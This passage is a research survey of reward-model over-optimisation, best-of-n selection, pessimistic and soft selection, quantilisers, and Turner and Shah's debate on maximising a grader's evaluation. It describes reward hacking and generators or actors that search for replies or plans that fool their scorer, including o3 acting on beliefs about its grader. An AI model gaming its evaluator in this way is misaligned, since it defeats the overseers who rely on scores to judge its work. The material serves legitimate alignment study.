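The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Collecting human judgments at every level of optimisation would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a generator against those models, and tracked the gold reward.

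The gold reward rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these formulas for the change in gold reward:

best-of-n: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly errors outweigh that gain. For best-of-n, the peak is at *d* = α/(2β). Larger reward models had later and higher peaks.

The normal example explains the first term of the best-of-n formula, α*d*, because the winner's quality grows roughly in proportion to the square root of ln *n*, and so to *d*. Nothing in the example corresponds to the second term, −β*d*², so the decline that Gao and his co-authors measured is evidence against independent normal errors. Their generators and reward models are old, however, so we can infer little about current models from their values of α and β.

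### One peak or more

A reward model can be right about most replies and still make quality peak early as selection increases. Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1 and equals a reply's percentile in the scorer's ranking, except that every reply in the top 5% has quality 0. This scorer orders about 90% of random pairs correctly. The average quality of a single reply is 0.45. It rises to 0.62 for best-of-4 but falls to 0.39 for best-of-16, which is worse than not selecting.

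Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem about the shape of such curves. It states that for any bounded true quality, the average quality of the selected reply either moves in one direction as *n* grows or turns exactly once. That leaves four regimes:

- monotonic improvement, where quality keeps rising;
- reward hacking, where it rises and then falls;
- "reward grokking", where it falls and then rises;
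- immediate decline, where any selection makes the output worse.

The regime depends on how quality changes with score at the two ends of the ranking. Reward hacking occurs when quality rises with score among the lowest-scoring replies but falls as score rises among the highest-scoring ones.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose quality is 0 for the lower half of the ranking, 0.6 from there up to the 99th percentile, 0.2 up to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The selected reply's average quality is 0.30 with one sample, 0.57 with 8, 0.24 with 400 and 0.99 with 50,000, so it changes direction twice as *n*, the number of samples, grows. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with *n*. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a narrower version, that average quality plotted against *n* can't change direction more times than quality plotted against rank. The four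 regimes cover every case only if quality plotted against rank changes direction at most once.

For their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues followed Gao's design. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had written 12,600 replies to each prompt, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, provided the gold reward. They trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Each of these smaller reward models then scored about 10 million replies to 800 prompts.

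In some runs with flipped labels, the gold reward rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. Other small models' scores conflicted with AlpacaRM's from the start, so the best policy was to ignore the small models' scores. The experiment shows that the gold reward can rise and then fall without anyone planting an error at the top of the ranking. But the small models had 44 million parameters, which is tiny for a reward model, and the gold reward has errors too.

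### How often selection makes things worse

Tests with known answers avoid the need for a gold reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used an OpenAssistant reward model to choose among answers from Llama 3.2 3B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) reports that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, can also fail. With at most 48 samples, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell while the model's scores kept rising.

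Such cases may be uncommon. Gui, Shao and colleagues reanalysed a public collection with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were better than average. The six exceptions were all on one programming test. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on that test peaked at two samples and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three other reward models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, any selection reduced accuracy, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at 32 samples.

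These results only go up to 32 samples. With 64, about half of the selected replies come from the top 1% of the ranking. A fault confined to the top 0.1% rarely matters at *n* = 16, but it can affect up to 63% of calls at *n* = 1,000. So a developer who sees quality still rising at 32 samples can't assume it will keep rising.

### Two verdicts on best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close any selection method can get to an ideal one when the scorer makes errors. Their answer depends on coverage, which they measure with a coefficient *C*. For each reply, they divide the ideal method's probability of giving it by the generator's, and *C* is the average of this ratio over the ideal method's replies. If the ideal method chooses only among acceptable replies and these make up 5% of the generator's output, *C* is 20.

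Let ε be the scorer's typical error on the generator's replies, or more exactly the square root of its mean squared error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most

*C*/*n* + ε√*n*

The first term falls as *n* grows, because a good reply is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term comes from the factor-*n* bound. Selection can make badly misjudged replies up to *n* times as common, so the mean squared error can rise to *n*ε² and the typical error to ε√*n*. If ε is 0.05, the typical error can reach 0.2 at *n* = 16 and 1, the whole range of the scale, at *n* = 400.

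Choosing *n* well balances the two terms, but the shortfall can still be proportional to ε^⅔, whereas the best possible method's shortfall is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring coverage and constants. The gap arises because increasing *n* yields better candidates but also exposes the system to more of the scorer's errors. Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is not optimal in general, although it comes close when answers are either right or wrong.

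Contrary to the earlier paper, Sriraman and Block find that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Their result differs because they judge the system by its win-rate instead of its average true quality, and measure the scorer's error by how often it puts two ordinary replies in the wrong order. Both choices are reasonable, since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores and developers train reward models on comparisons.

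This result depends largely on using win-rate as the measure. In the cases that made best-of-n look bad, the scorer gives a few rare replies scores that are far from their true quality. Those replies can change average quality a lot, but they barely affect the win-rate, which counts a disastrous reply as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one. A system that is a little better 99% of the time and does serious damage the other 1% would have a win-rate of 99%. The result helps explain why best-of-n works well for ordinary chat, but it offers little assurance against rare, severe failures.

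Sriraman and Block's guarantee also weakens as *n* grows, roughly in proportion to *n* times the share of pairs the scorer puts in the wrong order. The explicit reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on chat got about a quarter of new pairs wrong. At that rate, the guarantee is empty once *n* reaches four. Best-of-n often works with many more samples, so the theory must be leaving out something that helps, perhaps that most errors occur between replies of similar quality.

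### Selecting less greedily

A system can reduce its exposure to the scorer's errors by not always returning the top-scoring reply. The table applies three rules of this kind to the four replies about the lamp, using the scores from the customers' reward model.

| Candidate reply | Score | Best-of-4 | Soft best-of-4 | Pessimistic selection | Random choice from the top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
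| Returns are closed | 0.4 | 0% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| The guarantee may cover it | 1.7 | 0% | 31% | 39% | 50% |
| Bring it in whenever you like | 2.3 | 100% | 57% | 54% | 50% |
| Contact customer services | −0.8 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Soft best-of-n gives each reply a probability proportional to exp(λ*r*), where *r* is its score. The table uses λ = 1. Setting λ to 0 would make all four replies equally likely, and a very large λ would reproduce best-of-n.

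Huang and colleagues propose pessimistic selection, which subtracts a threshold from every score and discards replies that score below it. It picks each of the other replies with probability proportional to the remainder, its score minus the threshold. The method sets the threshold so that the remainders, divided by a constant β, average 1 over all the candidates, with discarded replies counted as 0. With β = 1, the threshold here is 0.13. Because a reply's probability rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially, one enormous score has less influence. The full method uses fresh samples to draw from this distribution.

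The last rule, from Sriraman and Block, is a form of quantiliser that returns a random reply from the top 1/*M* of the candidates. With *M* = 16, the system could draw 1,000 replies and pick one of the best 63 at random. Rare errors could then become at most about 16 times as likely as in a single draw, which is also the limit for best-of-16, because drawing more replies only makes the cutoff for the top sixteenth more precise.

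All three rules still return the false promise at least half the time. They don't detect that this particular score is wrong, so they make every high-scoring reply less likely, including the good ones. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) criticizes pessimistic methods for this, because they may pass over an outstanding reply that the scorer has scored correctly.

Huang and colleagues tested pessimistic selection on answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with a budget of 8,192 samples. The figures below are changes in accuracy relative to a single answer.

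| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| GSM8K, pessimistic | +0.9% | +5.6% | +12.0% | +12.4% |
| MMLU mathematics and chemistry, best-of-n | −5.6% | +7.6% | +25.4% | +16.2% |
| MMLU mathematics and chemistry, pessimistic | −0.7% | +14.3% | +24.5% | +21.1% |
| MATH, best-of-n | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |
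| MATH, pessimistic | +3.4% | +18.4% | +41.5% | +26.7% |

Pessimism helped most with the weaker reward models, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. Even with thousands of samples, best-of-n beat a single answer in ten of the twelve combinations. A better reward model made far more difference than a more careful rule. The comparison slightly favours pessimism, since the researchers report its results at the best setting of β but did not tune *n* for best-of-n.

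### What each remedy needs to know about true quality

Each of these rules has a setting that controls how far to trust the scorer, and the right value depends on the scorer's errors. In theory, the best β for pessimistic selection depends on ε and *C*, neither of which an operator normally knows.

HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the setting from data. It takes a sample of replies with both their proxy scores and their true quality, and converts the scores to percentiles. It then looks for the point where a little more selection would neither raise nor lower average quality. For best-of-n, this is the *n* that solves

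∫₀¹ *q*(*u*)(1 + *n* ln *u*)*u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = 0

where *q*(*u*) is the average quality at percentile *u*. In a test where they made the scorer wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 replies, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true quality than best-of-n from around 50 samples upwards.

An operator has to do this calibration only once per system, but it requires true-quality ratings. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model judge or a reward model too expensive to run on every call. That model's errors still affect the system, but less severely, because they influence one setting instead of every choice. If the quality curve turns more than once, the solution may be a low point or a minor peak.

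Gui, Shao and colleagues use labelled answers to decide whether to limit *n*. They estimate the quality of the top-ranked answers on half of the prompts for a task, cap *n* if that quality is below average, and check the result on the other half. Compared with always using 32 samples, this raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points over all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six with bad top scores. A rank-based version of soft best-of-*n* did almost as well.

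Yu, Wu and Block try to avoid quality labels. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary replies from the generator. When the network predicts badly, the reply is probably unusual, and the reward model's score is less trustworthy. The system subtracts a penalty from that score in proportion to the prediction error. At 512 samples, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%. The network had seen only GSM8K problems in training, but accuracy on BigBench-Hard still rose from 1.7% to 11.0%.

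Using the penalty without the reward model worked even better on BigBench-Hard, at 22.1%. Picking the most ordinary reply worked better than picking the one the reward model preferred, so the reward model was making selection worse there. An operator still needs to know which answers are right to find the best strength for the penalty, and on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples ranged from 72.5% to 81.0% depending on that strength. The penalty could also count against a reply for being unusually good.

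Ensembles, which combine several reward models, reduce the errors themselves. In the normal example, averaging four scorers with independent errors raises the winner's quality from 1.25 to 1.58. If half of the error variance is common to all four, quality rises only to 1.39, and adding more scorers cannot remove the common part. Reward models built on the same base model or trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that ensembles can reduce reward hacking, but Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that they do not eliminate it. Averaging the models equally requires no quality labels. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) instead calibrates each model's weight, which reduced reward hacking in mathematics and in questions about images.

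A simpler measure is to cap the scores. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tests this on a method that uses a reward model to steer each reply as the generator writes it. With strong steering and no cap, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 rated fewer than 40% of the replies at least as good as unsteered ones. A tight cap prevented this. In best-of-n, all replies scoring above the cap would tie. If the system breaks ties at random, the result resembles Sriraman and Block's rule. Someone also has to decide where to set the cap.

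An operator who has only the scores cannot settle these choices. Two reward models could produce the same set of scores even if one gave its top scores to the best replies and the other to the worst, and no analysis of the scores would distinguish them. Best-of-Tails selects more or less cautiously depending on the shape of the score distribution, an approach that assumes the shape is related to the errors. Gui, Shao and colleagues did not test that method, but they found that the spread of the top scores was no better than chance at predicting where a cap on *n* would help. The measured quality of the top-ranked answers and the reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs both predicted this almost perfectly, but measuring either requires knowing which answers are correct.

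## The argument against maximising an evaluation

The limits on how far best-of-n can amplify a scorer's errors hold only if the generator is not steered towards the score as it writes its candidates. In a series of essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, Alex Turner argued that developers should not deliberately build a system that aims at a high evaluation. He had already argued that training on a reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward.

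### Searching for the plan a scorer likes best

Turner's example has an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them. Suppose the developers want diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and an actor whose only aim is to find the plan with the highest estimate. Turner concludes from three premises that the actor will look for plans that fool the grader.

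A plan is a sequence of actions, so the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Ten options at each of 30 steps give 10³⁰ plans.

One problem with maximising an evaluation is that nobody can build a scorer that rates every possible plan correctly. Among 10^30 plans, a scorer that badly overrated only one in a billion billion would still overrate a trillion. If the scorer is a group of people who think about each plan for 5,000 years, some long sequence of actions will impair their judgment and make them write down a huge number. If the scorer is a formula that counts the diamonds in existence in 100 years, the highest-scoring plan may be one that produces a lot of diamonds just for that moment.

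The last premise is that the actor searches for the maximum. A badly overrated plan can score higher than any accurately rated one, so a thorough enough search ends at an overrated plan.

Turner expects the same result for goals as simple as planting flowers or moving a single strawberry, so he doesn't think the complexity of human values is the cause. The result also doesn't depend on the actor tampering with the scorer. Everitt and colleagues' agents rate possible futures with their current reward function, which removes some reasons for tampering, but such an agent can still choose a future that this function overrates. A more intelligent scorer may not be enough either. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but perhaps not when the plan was designed to mislead the judge using knowledge of how it works. Turner is about 95% confident that developers will not train a scorer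 that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the scorer is somewhat more intelligent.

The premise about errors does not hold for every scorer. Turner accepts that no bad plan can get a high score from a scorer that gives 1 to a single plan its designers wrote out and 0 to everything else, but the designers must already know the plan. A correctly working proof checker is more useful because it accepts only valid proofs, including ones nobody has thought of, so maximising its score yields a real proof of the stated theorem. There are no comparable formal rules for deciding whether a plan carried out in the world is good.

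### Values that guide the search

Turner's alternative is an agent whose values influence which plans it considers but do not give it a number to maximise. He illustrates the difference with a mother who makes one child care only about plans that she would judge to be hard-working and well-behaved, and makes another care about working hard and behaving well.

At first they act alike. Then the first child notices that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, gives slightly higher marks to plans that involve being near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time near the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that some scribbles on a blackboard make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second child has no reason to look for the scribbles, because they would not involve any work.

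Turner also describes the second child's morning at school, when the child's friends are talking about a video game. The child predicts that he will daydream in mathematics class if he stays, so he asks a classmate about a homework problem and walks away. His wish to work hard has changed his behaviour, but he never searched for the plan he would rate highest.

On this account, a value is a large collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Valuing candy might include reaching for it when it is in view and planning to get some when hungry. Someone who lost one of these habits would still value candy. A gap in a scorer can do more damage, because a search for the highest score will tend to find it.

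An agent of this kind can also reason about what to think about. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that imagining a highly persuasive superintelligence might trick it into a plan that produces none. That gives it a reason to think about something else, whereas an actor that wants a high rating has a reason to keep imagining the superintelligence.

Turner accepts that such an agent can still make mistakes. A commenter called tailcalled suggested that the hard-working child might read about neurosurgery and ask a friend to operate on his brain to cure his daydreaming. Turner agreed that the child could make a mistake like this, and said his point was only that the child would not be looking for one.

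### Shah's reply

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that a system which searches a large space of plans will exploit a flawed scorer. He disagreed that this favours Turner's alternative, because developers also have to get the right values into the agent. They might end up with an agent like a child who values difficult work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. If trainers reward the agent because they mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones, it may come to value pictures and use all its intelligence to produce them.

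Turner answered that values don't have to be exactly right. If one person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones, superintelligent versions of both would still make diamonds. He expects that an AI aiming for high evaluations of its diamond production would not make them. Shah accepted that removing one habit from a value may be harmless. He was concerned about a value aimed at the wrong thing, which would steer the agent's planning just as strongly as the right value would.

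Steven Byrnes, another commenter, made the related point that a programmer's idea of a diamond can differ from the idea in the agent's weights, just as it can differ from the scorer's. The agent may then adopt a plan that it regards as a clever way to make diamonds but the programmer regards as an exploit. In that case the programmer doesn't get diamonds, even though the agent has no internal conflict.

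The essays therefore compare an agent that has successfully acquired a value for diamonds with a scorer that has errors. If both designs succeeded completely, the scorer would rate every plan correctly, and maximising its ratings would do no harm. If both failed, the actor would fool the scorer, and the agent meant to value diamonds would pursue something its developers never wanted.

A commenter who defended Turner replied that the two designs need different things to succeed. With a scorer, the actor has to pursue the ratings as intended and the ratings have to be right about every plan the actor can find, whereas with values, developers only need an agent that cares about the right thing. Shah thought that both designs depend on judging plans accurately. Trainers who can't tell diamonds from pictures of diamonds will reward the wrong behaviour, and trainers who can tell them apart can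 build that ability into a scorer. He admitted that the argument was loose, since judgments good enough for training might not be good enough for a scorer that an actor is trying to fool.

Turner's case is strongest at that gap, but the gap narrows when training itself is intense. Reinforcement learning also searches for behaviour that its reward rates too highly, so trainers' errors become more common as training continues.

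### An agent that checks its own evaluations

Shah also questioned whether thinking about one's own thinking distinguishes the two designs. A scorer could also examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject plans that would make the actor more intelligent without improving the scorer to match. An agent that values diamonds, meanwhile, has to defend its own concept of a diamond. If it finds a more efficient process that leaves impurities, it must decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, and its search for efficiency will keep testing that boundary.

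Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, adopts the first that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. Shah pointed out that this program also chooses plans by their evaluations, and asked why it was not an example of what Turner opposed.

Turner replied that the two agents would think of different plans because they were trained differently. An agent rewarded for high ratings would learn to suggest studying the scorer's code, whereas an agent rewarded for diamonds would learn to suggest ways of making diamonds. He admitted he was still unsure exactly how to define the distinction. Shah answered that the comparison then depends on the training, which the essays had left out to focus on the finished agent's motivation.

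After the exchange, Turner still thought it much harder to get good results from an actor that pursues ratings. The commenter who had defended him agreed that this was not obvious, but still found values more promising. Shah said that if he had to choose, he would currently prefer the scorer for cases where people don't yet know what they want, because a scorer can favour plans that help them find out. He and the commenter agreed that one advantage of a scorer is that people can redirect the agent after training by changing what the scorer rewards.

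Later evidence partly supports Shah's doubts about instilling values. Højmark and colleagues rewarded o3 for its work on tasks, but this did not make it care only about the tasks, since its behaviour also depended on what it believed about its grader. The experiment was a single training run without safety training, so it does not show that developers can't do better.

### Sampling and aiming at the score

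Turner's argument applies very differently to two systems that could share the same scorer and the same line of code for choosing the highest score.

In the first system, a scaffold picks among *n* samples from a generator that does not optimise for the score. The scorer still gives wrong scores to many of the enormous number of possible replies, but the system searches only the *n* it draws. An exploit appears among them only if the generator would have written it anyway, as it did with the false promise about the lamp. The scorer therefore has to be accurate mainly on replies that this generator is likely to write.

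Turner doesn't object to selection of this kind. He says someone who thinks of a few plans, rates them and picks the best is not optimising for ratings. If he were choosing among three research projects while grumpy about one, he might reject the best project, but he would not expect a disaster. Shah added that considering only a few plans provides no safety by itself, because it matters where those plans came from.

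In the second system, the generator has a model of the scorer and aims at a high score. All three premises can now hold, because the generator searches for the maximum internally before the scaffold receives any candidates. The scorer has to be accurate on every reply the generator can find, including ones it would never have written otherwise.

Suppose one ordinary reply in 100,000 contains wording that makes the shop's policy scorer give full marks to a false promise. With the first system, best-of-16 returns such a reply in at most 16 of every 100,000 calls. If the generator in the second system works out the wording and uses it in half of its attempts, nearly every call will include at least one such reply. Even with *n* reduced to 1, half of all replies would contain the wording. An audit based on the first generator's replies would reveal little about the second, even though both use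 the same scorer.

Many systems fall between the two. AlphaEvolve's generator may not be optimising for its scores, but the loop around it searches for the maximum. Training a generator on a scorer's ratings can similarly push its weights towards maximising those ratings. A developer who wants the first kind of system can exclude the scorer's ratings, and any description of how the scorer works, from the generator's training and prompt. The shop's assistant needs the returns policy, for instance, but not a description of how a second model will grade its replies. This may not be enough, since a capable model could guess that something is grading it.

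This also complicates the case for readable scorers. If a generator is maximising the score and can read the scorer's code or policy, the text that helps an auditor find gaps will also help the generator find them.

### Choosing at random from the best options

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser, a compromise between maximising a score and ignoring it. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, so a 0.1-quantiliser picks from the top tenth (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

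This limits how much harm a bad scorer can do. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution, and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser keeps the highest-scoring actions until their base probabilities add up to *q*, and gives the rest a probability of zero. It then divides the kept probabilities by *q* so that they add up to 1. If an action falls across the cutoff, the quantiliser counts only the part of its probability that fits. For every action, therefore,

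*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does that the score leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The left side is the quantiliser's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of acting on the base distribution. The quantiliser's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times as high. This limit holds for any scorer, including one that ranks harmful actions above harmless ones.

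Suppose the shop takes 10,000 replies written by its staff as the base distribution. Ten of them each make a false promise that costs the shop £50, so a randomly chosen reply costs 5p on average. In the worst case, the scorer ranks those ten replies above all the others.

| Method | Replies it chooses from | Chance of a false promise | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random staff reply | 10,000 | 0.1% | £0.05 |
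| 0.1-quantiliser | 1,000 | 1% | £0.50 |
| 0.01-quantiliser | 100 | 10% | £5 |
| Highest score | 1 | 100% | £50 |

Best-of-10 makes any class of replies at most ten times as common, the same limit as a 0.1-quantiliser. If scores follow a normal distribution, the quantiliser's choice averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for best-of-10. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good.

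Taylor also proved that no other method can offer a better guarantee if only the hidden cost's average under the base distribution is known. If a method makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely, all the hidden cost might come from that action. If it takes an action that the base distribution never takes, the possible cost is unlimited. RLHF's KL penalty offers no such guarantee, because it limits only an average.

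### When the guarantee fails

The proof requires hidden effects to be harmful or neutral. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends it to hidden benefits of limited size and shows that it fails if the benefits can be unlimited. The base distribution might then have a good average only because rare, huge benefits offset rare, huge harms, and a quantiliser could keep the harms and discard the benefits. If benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. If only benefits are unlimited, the best guarantee comes from either copying or maximising.

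Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise them leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating. The third agent was supposed to drive a car to a finish line but earned points for being far to the right, so it stayed on a hillside. Human players supplied the base distribution, with between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task.

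The quantilisers had better true performance than the maximising agents on all three tasks. But they did clearly better than imitating the players only with the robot, and only when choosing from the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball, even though pinball was the one task that met the conditions for the guarantee. This may be because the quantilisers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the method in the proof.

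*When to use quantilization* adds that a quantiliser is useful only if fairly common actions score much better than average. Otherwise it adds risk for little gain. MIRI notes that using quantilisers repeatedly is also a problem. If an agent applies a 0.1-quantiliser separately to each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of steps can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Applying it once to whole ten-step plans limits the increase to a factor of 10, but requires a base distribution over those plans.

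The choice of base distribution matters most, because the guarantee is only relative to it. If one action in a million from the base distribution is catastrophic, a 0.01-quantiliser could raise the rate to one in 10,000. Turner objects that nobody has said which base distribution and cutoff would work for a powerful agent. If every sequence of actions is equally likely, almost none will produce diamonds, and a cutoff strict enough to select those that do would permit an enormous increase in harm. Human behaviour is a better starting point, but it may not include any way to do what the developers want.

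For a language model system, the obvious base distribution is the generator's own output. Sriraman and Block's rule already uses it, picking at random from the highest-scoring replies, although a comment in Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantiliser an open problem. The guarantee is useful if the generator rarely writes harmful replies. If half of its replies are attempts to fool the scorer, a tenfold limit rules out nothing, and the top tenth may all be successful attempts.
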